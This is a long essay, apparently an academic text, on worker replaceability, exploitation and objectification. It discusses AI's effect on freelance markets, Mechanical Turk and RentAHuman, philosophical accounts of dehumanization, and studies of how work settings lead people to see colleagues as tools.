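For any replacement cost *c* between 0 and 40, the wage is 60 + *c*/2. This assumes an even split, and a tougher negotiator might get more than half. But when replacement is free, there is nothing to bargain over, so the wage is 60 however tough the negotiator is.

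The employer's attitude is the same in every row. He may admire the worker and know her children's names. He doesn't need to threaten her as long as they both know about the substitute. He could still choose to pay her 80, but a competitor who pays 60 might then undercut his prices.

An employer's beliefs about workers do matter, because he bargains according to what he thinks a replacement would cost. If he wrongly believes that all packers are alike, he may offer an unusually good one 60 and lose her to someone who offers 70. Misjudging workers can therefore cost him money, so he has a selfish reason to see them accurately.

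When replacing a worker is free, her wage falls to what she could get elsewhere. Suppose her work is worth 100 to her employer. If other employers would pay her and her substitute 95, this one has to pay 95 too. If both workers have rent due and would accept 30, the wage falls to 30.

The same reasoning applies to working conditions. A worker who can get an equally good job tomorrow has little to fear from dismissal. But if a warehouse worker would need six weeks to find one, and the warehouse can replace her overnight, the manager can raise the pace or ignore her sore wrist, and she may put up with it.

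### Competitive wages and exploitative ones

A wage of 60 is exploitative if the employer takes unfair advantage of the worker, but philosophers disagree about what makes an advantage unfair. Alan Wertheimer's *Exploitation* (1996) compares the actual price with the price in a hypothetical competitive market, where neither side can profit from the other's special difficulties. By this standard, 60 is fair if many employers competing for many workers would pay it.

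Competition among workers is not enough to keep wages far below what the workers produce. If ten warehouses could each make 100 a day from a packer, one that paid 60 would lose its staff to another that paid 70 and still kept 30. The gap of 40 could persist because this warehouse has expensive machines that the others lack, and much of the 40 pays for them. In that case, the wage may be competitive. But the gap could also persist because there is only one warehouse in town, or because the warehouses have agreed not to hire each other's staff. Then the employer is profiting from the lack of competition, and the same wage is exploitative by Wertheimer's standard.

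An objection is that even a perfectly competitive market can produce wages that nobody can live on, if enough people need work and the work is worth little. Ruth Sample's *Exploitation* (2003) offers a different standard, by which people exploit others when they gain from them in a way that disregards what those others need to live well. This explains what seems wrong with starvation wages. But it also condemns an employer who offers a poor woman a bad job, and not the people who offer her nothing. The employer's defenders will point out that she is better off with the job.

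That defence shows that banning the job might hurt her, but not that the terms are fair, since the mother who accepted the rich man's offer also thought she would gain from it. Judging the wage of 60 requires knowing why the worker has no better offer and whether she can live decently on it. The answers don't depend on whether the employer sees her as a machine.

### AI and the market for skill

New technology can make it easier to replace a skilled worker. In several experiments, generative AI improved the performance of less skilled workers more than that of skilled ones. If clients expect this, they may care less about skill and more about price, a change some economists call the commoditization of labour.

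In *Human Capital, AI, and Labor Commoditization*, Siddiq and Zhang (2026) looked for this change on Upwork, a website where clients hire freelancers for short contracts. They followed 49,610 freelancers across about 2.26 million contracts from January 2021 to March 2026. They divided each freelancer's profile into self-description, credentials, reputation on the site and hourly rate. The first three count as signals of human capital, the skills and experience that make a person productive.

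Much of this information was text, so Siddiq and Zhang used a language model to turn it into lists of numbers, with similar numbers for texts with similar meanings. A statistical model then predicted how many contracts each freelancer would win in each quarter. To measure how much each part of the profile mattered, they calculated its Shapley value by running the model with every combination of the four parts and averaging how much adding that part changed the prediction.

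They then compared how exposed and unexposed trades changed around the release of ChatGPT in November 2022. A trade's exposure to AI was measured by the share of its tasks that a language model could help people finish in half the time without loss of quality. Exposure varied widely, from translation, which had the most, to trades such as audio production, which had none. This comparison, called a difference-in-differences design, cancels out anything that affected all freelancers equally.

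Contracts fell by about 7.0% in the most exposed trades relative to unexposed ones. The combined contribution of the human-capital signals to predicted demand fell by about 7.8%, while the contribution of price rose by 1.1%. In the last four quarters of the study, these changes reached 10.1% and 1.8%.

These figures are weaker evidence than they seem. The four contributions have to add up to predicted demand, so when demand fell, at least one of them had to fall too. Siddiq and Zhang acknowledge this and put more weight on the rise in price. But their model also has no separate entry for a freelancer's trade, so it identifies translators only from the text. If clients need fewer translators, the words that identify a translator will predict fewer contracts, even if the remaining clients care about skill as much as before.

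A better test compares freelancers with strong and weak profiles. Strong profiles brought more contracts before ChatGPT, and afterwards this advantage shrank by an extra 6.2% in the trades most exposed to it. Demand also shifted towards cheaper freelancers, but only by 3.2% over the whole period, which is too small to distinguish from chance. The shift was statistically significant only in the last four quarters, when it reached 7.9%. Such a shift would be hard to explain if clients had started to treat a high price as a sign of quality.

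As a check, Siddiq and Zhang randomly shuffled the exposure scores among 102 lines of work 2,000 times. About 35% of the shuffles produced a change in the advantage of strong profiles at least as large as the real one, and about 41% did so for the shift between more expensive and cheaper freelancers. For the last four quarters, the figures were 17% and 12%. Far fewer shuffles matched both real changes at once (4.4% over the whole period and 0.5% in the last four quarters). These results make commoditization a plausible but unproven explanation.

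The data have other limits. The profiles and hourly rates come from a single snapshot in March 2026, so freelancers who had closed their accounts by then are missing. Graphic designers have an exposure score of zero and most software developers score close to zero, although image generators and coding assistants affect both trades. Because the data don't track individual clients, they can't show whether clients changed their minds or different clients arrived. The study measures the number of contracts, so it doesn't show whether freelancers' pay fell as the wage example would predict.

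Workers who use AI may also earn less for a reason unrelated to substitutes. *The AI Penalization Effect* (Kim, Schweitzer and colleagues, 2025) reports 11 studies with 3,846 participants. In one, 303 people imagined running a small business that usually paid graphic designers $40 to $60 for about an hour's work. All of them read that a new advertisement would take about an hour. They offered an average of $47, but $33 if the designer was going to use AI. The penalty also appeared when the researchers held the quality of the work constant, and in two studies with real gig workers and real money.

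The imaginary designers received smaller bonuses for using AI even when they had a steady job. Using AI reduced the average bonus from $27 to $15 for freelancers and from $31 to $16 for salaried designers. Four years of working together didn't reduce the penalty either. Kim and colleagues found that participants thought workers who used AI deserved less credit, and paid them less for that reason. This effect was weaker when cutting pay seemed less permissible, for example because of a stricter employment contract. So a contract seems to help when it limits what the employer may do, but permanent status alone isn't enough.

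People who held the output view would care only about the advertisement, so they would pay the same for it however the designer had made it. The participants also considered how much of the work was the designer's own. She earned about 30% less as a result, which shows that paying attention to the person behind the work does not always benefit that person.

### Hiring people through software

In some online labour markets, software replaces one worker with another. Amazon launched Mechanical Turk in 2005, naming it after an eighteenth-century chess-playing machine with a chess master hidden inside. Clients used it for small tasks that computers did badly, such as identifying objects in photographs. Amazon promised them "human intelligence through an API". An API, or application programming interface, is a set of commands one program uses to request something from another.

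According to Amazon Mechanical Turk's *FAQs*, a client posted a task with instructions, a reward and a time limit. If a qualified worker accepted the task but didn't submit an answer in time, it became available to other workers. After a worker submitted an answer, the client had 30 days to approve and pay for it or reject it. A worker who wanted to dispute a rejection could contact the client, who then received the worker's name and email address.

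Replacing a worker who ran out of time therefore cost the client almost nothing, as in the last row of the wage table. Clients distinguished between workers, since they could reserve tasks for people with a good record or a particular background, but they would accept anyone who met the requirements.

According to TechRepublic's *Amazon Mechanical Turk to Shut Down Sept. 30 After 21 Years* (2026), Mechanical Turk had more than 500,000 workers, and many tasks paid only a few cents. Amazon announced in August 2026 that it would close the service at the end of September. It gave no specific reason, but AI systems had taken over some of the simple work. Krista Pawloski, a worker and organizer, said some people still did the work full time and were worried.

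RentAHuman extends the idea to errands in the physical world. Alexander Liteplo and Patricia Tani launched the site in February 2026 so that AI agents, programs that carry out tasks with little supervision, could hire people. According to *At RentAHuman, AI Is the Boss and Humans Are 'Meatworkers'* (Becher, 2026), a developer connects an agent to the site, and the agent searches for people by location and hourly rate. It can message one of them directly or post a "bounty", a public listing to which people apply. The site holds the payment until the chosen person does the job and sends proof, usually a photograph, and the agent accepts it.

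Humans can also post tasks and choose workers themselves, and most listings seem to come from them. Mehta and Deshkumar (2026), in *Security Risks of AI Agents Hiring Humans*, collected the 303 listings publicly visible on February 20. About two-thirds came through the ordinary website and the rest through channels meant for software. Nearly all the listings, including every one from the software channels, were labeled "human", so applicants could not rely on the label to tell who or what was hiring them.

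A client browsing the site sees a worker's skills, location, hourly rate and any identity-verification badge. The job itself can reveal much more. In *Measuring Proof Burden in Public Bounty Listings*, YeckehZaare (2026) examined 779 job listings from May 31, all but one from RentAHuman. Of these, 37% asked for photographs, 31% for proof of identity and 19% for work or evidence on several occasions. These figures cover only what the listings requested, and many workers may never have provided it. But a client checking that the job was done could learn a worker's face, name and movements without learning whether the job was unpleasant or dangerous for that person.

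RentAHuman has far more workers than jobs. At the time of Mehta and Deshkumar's count, the site reported 539,000 registered workers, and the 303 listings had room for 12,049 people, or about one place for every 45 workers. There were more places than listings because a client can hire hundreds of people for the same small task, such as following an account on social media. Half the listings had at least 29 applications, and one had 7,815. The median pay was $25 per worker, excluding two joke listings.

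Becher reports that the site had more than 590,000 workers by March, and Tani said they had completed about 5,500 jobs, or roughly one for every 107 workers. A journalist from *Wired* cut his rate to $5 an hour and still found no work. The number of listings overstates demand, since clients had already cancelled 531 of the 981 records that YeckehZaare collected in May. Those counts include records that weren't jobs, which he later removed.

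RentAHuman's homepage, *Hire humans for any task*, puts the number of profiles at more than 787,000. Not everyone who signs up is looking for work. JURIST's *A Website Puts Human Labor Up for Rent* is by a lawyer who signed up mostly out of curiosity, then learned that bounties weren't available in Iran, where he was. But even if only one person in ten wanted work, the site would have had far too few jobs for them in its first months.

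The founders argue in *RentAHuman*, a profile by their investor Y Combinator, that AI will increase demand for human work because software can't pick up supplies, photograph the inside of a shop or record household chores to train robots. Tani also thinks people would enjoy having an AI boss, since it wouldn't yell at them or play office politics. The jobs benefit workers if they pay more than those workers could otherwise earn and the conditions are decent. A worker might reasonably care more about the money than about Liteplo's description of his business as "turning humans into API's endpoints" (an endpoint is an address to which a program sends requests).

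Others object to renting people at all. JURIST quotes an American labour newspaper from 1848: "when you sell your labor, you sell yourself." One reply, drawing on Kant's distinction, is that a person can put a price on an hour's work without putting one on herself. But this reply is less convincing when she has to take whatever terms she can get.

Liteplo has also said that bots need people and that "humans are special." Even if he is right, this gives an individual worker little protection, because a client may need a human without caring which one. Her bargaining power depends on how many others could do the job. If a client needs a photograph of a shop in a small town this afternoon, there may be only one registered person nearby, who can charge more than someone in a city with thousands of competitors. But anyone with a phone and an internet connection can follow an account on social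 media, so the people who do that work have almost no bargaining power.

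## Seeing a person as an object and treating a person as one

An employer who can replace his workers overnight can pay them badly even if he thinks highly of them. How he sees a worker can therefore differ from how he treats her. The warehouse manager could see a worker as a person or as an object, and could treat her as either, which gives four possible combinations. Suppose packer 214 has hurt her wrist, her packing rate has dropped, and she has a right to sick leave.

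| | He sends her a warning | He grants her the leave |
|---|---|---|
| **He thinks packing hardly hurts anyone** | He assumes she is slacking | He thinks she is making a fuss, but she has a doctor's note and he follows the rules |
| **He knows how much her wrist hurts** | He feels sorry for her, but he will lose his bonus if the rate stays low | He sees that she needs rest and sends her home |

Someone could check whether the manager sees the packers accurately by asking how much the work hurts, or by looking at how much the packers differ in skill and temperament. The sick-leave rules don't matter for this. Judging his conduct would mean finding out what the warehouse owes packer 214, whether by law, by contract or as a matter of decency, and whether she got it.

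A representational bias can be flattering. A manager who thinks packers are much tougher than office workers may admire them for it and give them heavier boxes. The manager who is worried about his bonus, by contrast, knows how much pain packer 214 is in but gives it too little weight, so correcting his beliefs wouldn't help her.

### Three accounts of dehumanization

Philosophers disagree about which of these managers, if any, dehumanizes packer 214. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy divides their accounts into three kinds. Harms-based accounts define dehumanization as treating people in a way that damages their humanity. Psychological accounts define it as thinking of people as less than human, and pluralist accounts allow both.

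In 2016 Mari Mikkola proposed a harms-based account, on which an act is dehumanizing if it indefensibly sets back a legitimate human interest and the setback amounts to a moral injury. Such interests are ones that most people share and that contribute to basic well-being, such as staying alive, keeping friends and choosing one's own plan of life. A setback is a moral injury if it damages the recognition of a person's value. A white lie can be wrong without being dehumanizing, because it may not set back any of these interests.

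Killmister (2023), in *A Metaphysics of Dehumanization*, notes that Mikkola also requires dehumanization to be connected with a social identity such as race or gender. By that test, a manager who ignores a packer's injury because the packer is a migrant may dehumanize her, but a manager who sends the same warning to everyone with a low packing rate may not.

Killmister's own account has no such requirement. She thinks "human" is a social status as well as a biological species. People maintain that status by the way they treat each other, much as they keep banknotes valuable by accepting them. If everyone refused one-dollar bills, those bills would stop being money, even if other notes kept their value. Similarly, a group of people can lose their status as human if others stop giving them what humans normally get, such as a name, rights and some ceremony when they die.

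Killmister calls this corrosive dehumanization, and her examples include institutions that treat people "as a number rather than a person". It doesn't require any particular attitude. She cites a report on nursing homes where staff, meaning no disrespect, called residents "the Os and the Qs", depending on whether their mouths hung open or their tongues hung out as well. She thinks the damage depends mostly on the power and influence of the people responsible. One manager who knows packers by number probably does little to change how society regards them, but a government or a very large employer could do much more.

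The philosopher David Livingstone Smith (2025) defends a psychological account in *Real Dehumanization*. He defines dehumanization as the attitude of thinking of others as less than human, meaning that they essentially have less intrinsic value than human beings. He thinks that people automatically see each other as human, but may also trust supposed experts who tell them that some group is not. They then hold both views at once, which makes the group seem monstrous to them. Smith thinks this state of mind functions to weaken people's inhibitions against violence and is never a mere oversight. None of the four managers dehumanizes anyone in this sense, because a manager who did would have to think of packers as a lower kind of being, which is a much stranger belief than that their work doesn't hurt.

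Smith defines dehumanization as a way of thinking to distinguish it from the harm it causes. If the word meant the harm itself, blaming a massacre on dehumanization would come close to blaming the massacre on itself. Smith therefore classes dehumanization as an attitude and objectification as a way of treating people. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that two things can belong to completely separate categories and still affect each other, as electrons and protons do.

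McDonald (2024), in *Dehumanizing Speech*, argues that this account leaves out people who see others as robots or objects. In one of her examples, from Primo Levi's memoir of Auschwitz, an overseer got oil on his hand and wiped it on Levi's back, without hatred or contempt, as if Levi were a piece of cloth. Nothing suggests that the overseer found Levi monstrous or thought of him as human.

McDonald also argues that speech and conduct can be dehumanizing in their own right, and compares dehumanization with derogation. It is derogatory for a man to think that women are stupid, to say so, or to yawn and turn away when a woman speaks. A child who repeats a sexist insult without understanding it has still said something derogatory. McDonald sees no reason why dehumanization should be different.

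Maria Kronfeldner's pluralist account distinguishes cognitive, rhetorical and behavioural dehumanization, which concern what people think, say and do. Kronfeldner (2020), in *Routledge Handbook of Dehumanization*, observes that each can occur without the others. A politician may call refugees vermin to win votes without believing it. Kronfeldner therefore warns against inferring one level from another, although each can influence the rest. Smith dislikes pluralist accounts because he thinks putting very different things under one name invites confusion. A critic could indeed make this mistake by quoting a callous memo as proof of what a manager believes, but using Kronfeldner's labels guards against it.

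Nussbaum also belongs with the pluralists, at least in the sentence where she introduces objectification as "the seeing and/or treating of someone as an object". The seven definitions on her list mention only treatment. Under the "and/or" wording, a manager objectifies packers if he sees them as objects, treats them as objects, or does both. This fits ordinary usage, but if a manager is called an objectifier, we don't know which of these he has done.

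Mikkola (2021), in *Why Dehumanization is Distinct from Objectification*, distinguishes between treating someone literally as a thing and treating them as if they were one. The second requires first recognising that they are human. The overseer who used Levi as a rag may have treated him literally as a thing, but the manager who sends packer 214 a warning can only be treating the packer as if they were one, because a warning is meant for someone who can understand it.

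### Whether a belief can wrong someone

The manager who thinks packer 214 is making a fuss gives her all the leave she is entitled to, so she has no complaint about his conduct, but she might still have one about what he thinks of her. *How can beliefs wrong* (2020) points out that people's self-esteem depends on what others believe about them, so those beliefs should have some moral importance. Someone who believes that others are inferior because of their race or sex insults them, even if he respects all their rights and they never find out.

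In that example the belief is false. Basu, in *The Wrongs of Racist Beliefs*, considers a harder case. Spencer, a waiter, believes that a black diner at one of his tables will tip less than the white diners. He cites research showing that black diners tip less on average, and says that he is only following the evidence. An average is weak evidence about any one diner, so Spencer may be less rational than he thinks. But Basu wants an objection to the belief that would work even if Spencer is only following the evidence.

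Basu assumes that Spencer wrongs the diner and then asks how. If Spencer has good evidence and has reasoned well from it, he hasn't made a mistake in reasoning. If he serves everyone equally well, he hasn't done anything wrong either. That leaves the possibility that he wrongs the diner by what he believes.

People who don't share Basu's assumption can say that Spencer would wrong the diner only by acting on his belief, for example by giving worse service. One reason is that moral duties seem to require control, and people can't choose their beliefs as they choose their actions. Another is that "racist" may lose its force if it applies to mere thoughts. Basu replies that people care about what others believe of them, not only how others act, and that moral responsibility may not require the kind of control people have over their actions.

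*There Is No Such Thing As Doxastic Wrongdoing* argues that beliefs themselves don't wrong people ("doxastic" means "to do with belief"), though the actions and attitudes that usually come with them may. If your partner thinks you have been drinking and leaves you, the leaving and some of your partner's attitudes may wrong you, but that doesn't show that the belief does. Likewise, Spencer's belief might seem wrong only because we imagine him sneering, or being pleased to have found evidence against black diners.

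Examples don't easily settle this, because beliefs usually come with other attitudes and failings. The manager who thinks packer 214 is making a fuss is probably irritated with her, and he has probably never asked her about the work. If he had asked, listened carefully and still been honestly mistaken, it would be much less obvious that he wrongs her. That favours the objection in his case, though perhaps not in Spencer's, where race makes even a careful belief seem insulting.

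*Doxastic wrongs, non-spurious generalizations and particularized beliefs* argues that the case for thinking that a belief can wrong someone doesn't depend on the belief being false or unfavourable. Suppose most agency packers leave within two months, and the manager assumes on a new packer's first morning that she will too. The packer might resent this even if she does leave. If her complaint is fair, people can be at fault for how they see others without having a representational bias.

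In *The Sovereignty of Good* (1970), the philosopher and novelist Iris Murdoch described a woman whose view of her daughter-in-law changes while her conduct stays the same. The woman thinks her son has married beneath him, and finds his wife good-hearted but unpolished, noisy and childish. She is a very correct person, so she hides this completely and behaves beautifully. Murdoch adds that the couple may have emigrated, or the daughter-in-law may have died, so there is no later conduct to judge. The woman then admits to herself that she may be snobbish and is certainly jealous, and decides to look again. Gradually she comes to see her daughter-in-law as refreshingly simple, spontaneous and youthful.

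Murdoch used this story to argue against philosophers who thought morality consisted only of outward choices. It also helps explain how people can have some control over how they see others. Nobody can drop a belief on command, but the mother-in-law could decide to pay attention, and doing so changed her view. The manager could do the same by spending a morning on the packing line.

The story doesn't show that the mother-in-law had wronged anyone, since jealousy and snobbery might be faults in her that did not wrong her daughter-in-law. It also isn't clear that she corrected an error, because "noisy" and "lively" can describe the same laugh. Murdoch believed that just and loving attention reveals people as they really are. But people can also fail to see the faults of someone they love, so a kinder picture isn't always more accurate.

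### Demeaning roles

Spencer and the mother-in-law have private opinions about individuals, whereas Jütten (2016), in *Sexual Objectification*, writes about the meaning a whole society gives to a group. Following MacKinnon, he argues that sexual objectification means imposing a social meaning on women that marks them as things for men to use. He thinks this wrongs women even if no one uses them, and that Nussbaum misses this wrong because she concentrates on use.

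His argument starts from how people present themselves. Everyone chooses what to reveal and hide, and relies on others to respond to the person they are trying to be. If others don't recognise that someone is presenting herself at all, she can hardly make claims on her own behalf or converse as an equal. People also need roles that others can understand, such as lawyer, friend or customer. If men can treat any woman as a sex object whatever role she is trying to play, they undermine her autonomy and her equal standing.

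Jütten illustrates this with a wife whose husband, when drunk, expects her to have sex with him because she is his wife. She agrees, but feels used. Jütten thinks she can complain both that her husband uses her without caring what she wants and that he sees her as someone whose role is to serve him sexually. She would still have the second complaint if he always fell asleep before anything happened. He may still admire her as a lawyer, since a demeaning view of a person can be limited to one part of her life.

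This argument doesn't depend on whether a belief alone can wrong someone, because a social meaning is public and affects what people can do. Jütten limits it to the sexual objectification of women in unequal societies, and it applies less easily to packers. Packer 214 can't present herself to the manager at all, because he sees only her rate. But she can leave that role at the end of her shift, whereas Jütten thinks men can make a woman's sexuality the issue in any situation. Packers would have a similar complaint if people in town also treated them as nothing but labour, for example by ignoring them at public meetings.

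### When the powerful make their picture true

Social meanings can also change the people they describe. Sally Haslanger argued in *On Being Objective and Being Objectified* (1993) that an objectifier sees someone as having by nature the qualities he wants them to have, and has the power to make them have those qualities. For example, men who want women to be submissive may believe that women are naturally submissive. If men have enough power, women who resist will suffer for it, and many will learn to submit. The men then see submissive women around them and conclude that they were right.

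People who objectify women are right that many women behave submissively, but they wrongly assume that they are seeing women under normal conditions, and that the behaviour therefore shows what women are like by nature. Rae Langton described the same process in *Sexual Solipsism* (2009), arguing that people normally change their beliefs to match the facts, but powerful people can sometimes change the facts to match their beliefs.

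Suppose a warehouse manager thinks that packers have no useful ideas, so he prescribes every movement and punishes anyone who tries another way. After a year nobody suggests anything. If he concludes that the packers have no ideas, he is wrong, because they have only stopped offering them. To discover the mistake, he would have to see what the same packers do under a manager who asks for suggestions.

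When employers act on the output view, some parts of it can come true more fully than others. An employer who splits a skilled job into steps that anyone can learn in an hour makes his workers easier to replace. But treating packers as if they felt no pain doesn't make packing painless; at most, it can make them stop mentioning the pain. So researchers who want to know whether a manager sees his packers inaccurately can't rely only on what the packers do or say in front of him.

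### Five links from a description to mistreatment

In its fullest form, the claim that the output view leads to mistreatment has five links:

1. Someone adopts a description of a person, for example as a unit that packs 110 items an hour.
2. Their beliefs about the person become distorted.
3. They give the person's interests less weight.
4. They gain from using the person, and are able to do it.
5. Nothing restrains them.

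Links 1 to 3 are changes in how someone thinks, while links 4 and 5 are facts about the situation that may already be true. A path like this can be unreliable even if each link is fairly strong. If each link held in 80% of the cases where the earlier ones did, all five would hold in only about a third of cases (0.8⁵ ≈ 0.33).

The words managers use aren't enough to show whether they see their staff as replaceable producers of output, because people can say "headcount" in a meeting without thinking of their staff that way the rest of the time. Smith, in *The Problem of Humanity and the Problem of Monstrosity*, points out a similar problem with animal slurs. People mostly use them to hurt or humiliate others, and someone can regard a group as subhuman without using them. Asking managers to describe their staff in their own words, before and after the warehouse introduces a screen that shows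 only rates, would give better evidence.

An experiment could test whether seeing people only as output distorts beliefs about them. Researchers would randomly assign some managers to see only packers' work rates, and others to also see names and a few personal details. Both groups would then estimate how much the work hurts and how much the packers differ from one another. Researchers would need to compare these estimates with the packers' own reports, preferably given in private. If the managers who saw only rates gave lower estimates of pain, those estimates might be more accurate, because the personal details might have led the other managers to exaggerate.

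Managers who see only the packers' rates may also give less weight to the packers' pain, apart from any distorted beliefs about it. To test this, researchers could give all the managers the same accurate information about the pain and ask how much output they would give up to prevent an hour of it. If managers who see only rates would give up less, the description affects how much they care, as well as what they believe.

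According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, some researchers think that dehumanizing people makes them seem to have less moral standing, while others think that the low standing comes first. Adrienne de Ruiter and others hold that denying people moral standing is itself dehumanization. On that definition, dehumanization can't cause the denial, so a study of cause and effect has to measure what managers believe about the packers separately from how much they care about them.

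If seeing people as objects leads to using them, a manager's view of the packers should affect how he treats them more when he can profit from a faster pace and has the authority to set it. Some research on violence fits this prediction. Rai, Valdesolo and Graham found in 2017 that dehumanizing attitudes increased people's support for violence that served another goal, but not for violence driven by moral judgments about the victims. However, they measured dehumanization only as the denial of agency and experience, and studies using other measures have found a connection with both kinds of violence. Supporting violence is also very different from setting a harsh packing rate.

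**Lack of restraint.** Researchers could follow the same managers before and after a change such as a new sick-pay law or the loss of a union. If distorted views lead to mistreatment when restraints are lacking, managers with distorted views should treat packers about as well as managers with accurate views do under strong rules, but worse than they do when the rules weaken. If both groups become equally harsh, the rules were protecting packers from something else, such as pressure to cut costs.

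These studies would have to measure managers' views before their conduct, because treating people as objects can also lead to seeing them that way. Kronfeldner observes that people sometimes adopt a dehumanizing view of others to justify what they have already done to them. Some researchers think that many people who take part in genocide see their victims as fully human at first, and stop doing so as they get used to the killing. The wish to use people might also come before the distorted view. According to Smith, people dehumanize their victims to suppress their inhibitions against violence that would benefit them, and one such benefit is exploiting others' labour. Researchers could try to tell these possibilities apart by asking new managers about the packers on their first day, and again after the managers have had to dismiss some packers.

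## How work and management lead people to see others as tools

Belmi and Schroeder (2020), in *Human “Resources”?*, tested whether a setting changes how people see each other. They edited the backgrounds of stock photographs of six people so that each person appeared either at work or somewhere else, such as a park. They asked 203 online participants to imagine meeting each person in the setting shown, then rate how much they agreed with five statements, such as that the person could be "a tool to get things done" or could be "disposable" once no longer useful.

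Participants agreed slightly more when the person was at work, averaging 4.82 on a seven-point scale against 4.46 elsewhere. The difference is about 0.3 standard deviations (a standard deviation measures how much answers vary). Participants also expected to be much more strategic and calculating at work, by about 0.9 standard deviations.

The average score was above the midpoint of the scale even in places like the park. This isn't surprising, since almost anyone could help someone else get something done. A taxi passenger who respects the driver would still agree that the driver is a means to an end. Of the five statements, the one about being disposable comes closest to the output view, but it fitted the rest of the scale worst. It fitted better when Belmi and Schroeder repeated the study with 100 people. The scale may therefore measure how useful a person seems more than whether they seem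 only useful.

The work settings also looked more formal and less comfortable than the others. To separate the effect of work from that of its surroundings, Belmi and Schroeder asked another 402 people to imagine that a colleague had invited them to a social hour, either at her home or in a conference room. Some read that most guests talked about business, and others read that most guests got to know each other personally. Participants expected more objectification when guests talked about business, by about 0.4 standard deviations, while the location made no clear difference.

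The study's design made part of this result almost inevitable, because the measure counted a weak wish to connect with others as objectification, and half the participants had just read that only a few guests came to get to know each other. On seven questions based on Nussbaum's list, such as whether participants would treat people as replaceable, the difference was only about 0.2 standard deviations.

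### Weighing costs and benefits

Belmi and Schroeder think people objectify each other more at work because work makes them weigh costs and benefits. In both studies, calculation and objectification were correlated, but this alone doesn't show that one causes the other. A better test is to change how much people calculate.

In another study, 809 single, employed people imagined meeting either a possible business partner or a date, found through a website. Half of them also read that they had decided to enjoy the moment without calculating whether the person was worth their time. Participants who didn't read this objectified the business partner much more than the date, by about 0.95 standard deviations. The gap was about 0.2 among those who did.

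This is Belmi and Schroeder's best evidence that calculation matters, because they assigned the instruction at random. But some of the questions closely resembled the instruction. One was whether participants would see the relationship as worth their time only if it helped them reach their goals. People who had just read that they weren't calculating this would probably say no. Belmi and Schroeder reply that the instruction affected answers about business partners more than answers about dates, so participants weren't merely complying. That is reasonable, but people may already have planned to enjoy their date, in which case the instruction had less room to change their answers.

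Calculation doesn't always go with objectification. When Belmi and Schroeder asked workers about their day, people reported more calculation but less objectification in intellectually engaging situations. Solving a hard problem with a colleague may take a lot of strategy, but it also requires an interest in what the colleague thinks.

Companies might encourage calculation through their language. Belmi and Schroeder took the mission statements of the 20 largest companies on the Fortune 500 and removed the names. They had 240 people rate how calculative individual words were, which gave them a list of 122 words such as "profit", "data" and "achieve". These made up between 3% and 15% of each statement. Then 503 people who were open to a new job each read four statements and judged how the company would treat its employees.

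Statements with more calculative words seemed more objectifying (a correlation of 0.54, where 1 would be a perfect match) and made the company less attractive to work for (−0.46). Amazon's statement, which mentioned "relentlessly high standards", seemed the most objectifying, and AT&T's, which began with its passion to serve customers and employees, seemed the least. Because there were only 20 statements, the true correlation between calculative words and perceived objectification could plausibly be from about 0.1 to 0.8. Belmi and Schroeder didn't change the wording of any statement, so readers may have been reacting to something else in the text. Job seekers' impressions are also weak evidence of how managers at these companies see their staff.

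### Objectifying colleagues or just not being close to them

People may behave differently in real encounters than they imagine. Belmi and Schroeder therefore texted 154 full-time workers twice a day for a week and asked about any conversation they were having. Participants rated whether they were talking to the person only because they needed something, whether they wanted to be close to them, and whether they were genuinely interested in their thoughts and feelings. In a second study, 184 workers answered similar questions each evening for ten days. The two studies covered 2,300 interactions.

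Objectification was much higher at work in both studies, by about 0.8 standard deviations in the second. But the gap shrank considerably when Belmi and Schroeder adjusted for other differences between work and the rest of life, as it had in the study with photographs.

| What participants judged | Gap between work and other settings | Gap after adjustment | What the adjustment covered |
|---|---|---|---|
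| People in photographs | 0.43 on a 7-point scale | 0.25 | Participants' moods and their ratings of the people and places |
| Their own interactions, reported by text | 1.42 on a 6-point scale | 0.43 | Closeness, pleasantness, personality, job and background |
| Their own interactions, reported each evening | 1.14 on a 7-point scale | 0.24 | Features of the situation, such as duties, conflict, pleasure and sociability |

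In the text-message study, adjusting for closeness alone reduced the gap from 1.42 to 0.48. Most of the original difference may therefore arise because people are closer to friends and family than to colleagues. The adjusted figures could, however, be too low. If work discourages people from getting close to each other, and this leads them to see each other as tools, adjusting for closeness removes part of the effect that Belmi and Schroeder wanted to measure.

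Someone who doesn't want to be close to the colleague who books the meeting rooms will also get a higher objectification score on the three questions, even if she would immediately help him in an emergency. None of the questions is about whether she would ignore his pain or think him replaceable.

In their last study, Belmi and Schroeder surveyed 440 full-time employees twice, a few days apart, and asked them to describe objectification at work in their own words. Their answers covered a wide range of treatment. One employee admitted to contacting the man who looked after the phone system only when something needed fixing. Another had assigned dangerous tasks to people "without the option to consider the human factor". Only the second case is much like that of the warehouse manager. A third employee described being objectified, reporting that they felt like "just a number" and that their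 employer never took illness into consideration.

Employees who reported more objectification in the first survey felt less of a sense of belonging (a correlation of −0.54) and were less satisfied with their jobs (−0.45) in the second. They also admitted to more rudeness towards colleagues (0.40) and thought more about leaving (0.35). When Belmi and Schroeder adjusted for personality, type of job and workplace culture, these four links weakened but remained, while a link with being less helpful disappeared.

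Unhappy employees may notice more objectification, or describe ordinary dealings more harshly. One question asked whether someone with the same skills could easily replace the respondent. An employee could truthfully say yes because many others could do her job, even if everyone at work thought highly of her.

Belmi and Schroeder found that people at work reported more objectification when they had a job to get done, when the situation was unpleasant, or when someone might be deceiving them. They reported less when the situation was sociable. A manager might therefore be more likely to see the same packers as tools during a rushed shift than at lunch. The type of organization mattered less. Belmi and Schroeder found no sign that people in businesses and government agencies objectified others more than people in non-profits did, or that the size of the organization made a difference.

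### Power and useful people

Managers also have power over the people they work with. According to the Stanford Social Innovation Review, Deborah Gruenfeld and colleagues found in 2008 that executives tended more than MBA students to view their relationships as a means to personal success. The researchers then ran five experiments that varied how powerful participants felt and what goals they were given. Participants who felt powerful preferred the company of people who could advance their goals, even when those people weren't very nice.

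Gruenfeld doesn't think this is all bad, and says that objectification is "what makes organizations work", because leaders have to involve other people in their plans. This is a good defence of using people, but it doesn't justify using them as mere tools. Preferring useful people also doesn't require any false belief about them, since a manager who always asks for the fastest packer may know exactly how tired that packer is.

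To learn whether power causes objectification, researchers need to compare people who have power with people in equal relationships and people who have little power. In *Low power individuals in social power research* (2018), Schaerer, du Plessis and colleagues found that none of 13 earlier studies of power and objectification had systematically compared low power with equal power. They repeated one of Gruenfeld's methods with all three groups. Each participant described a work partner they had power over, one who was an equal, or one who had power over them. They then rated how far they agreed with statements about the partner, such as that they thought more about what they could get from the partner than what they could give.

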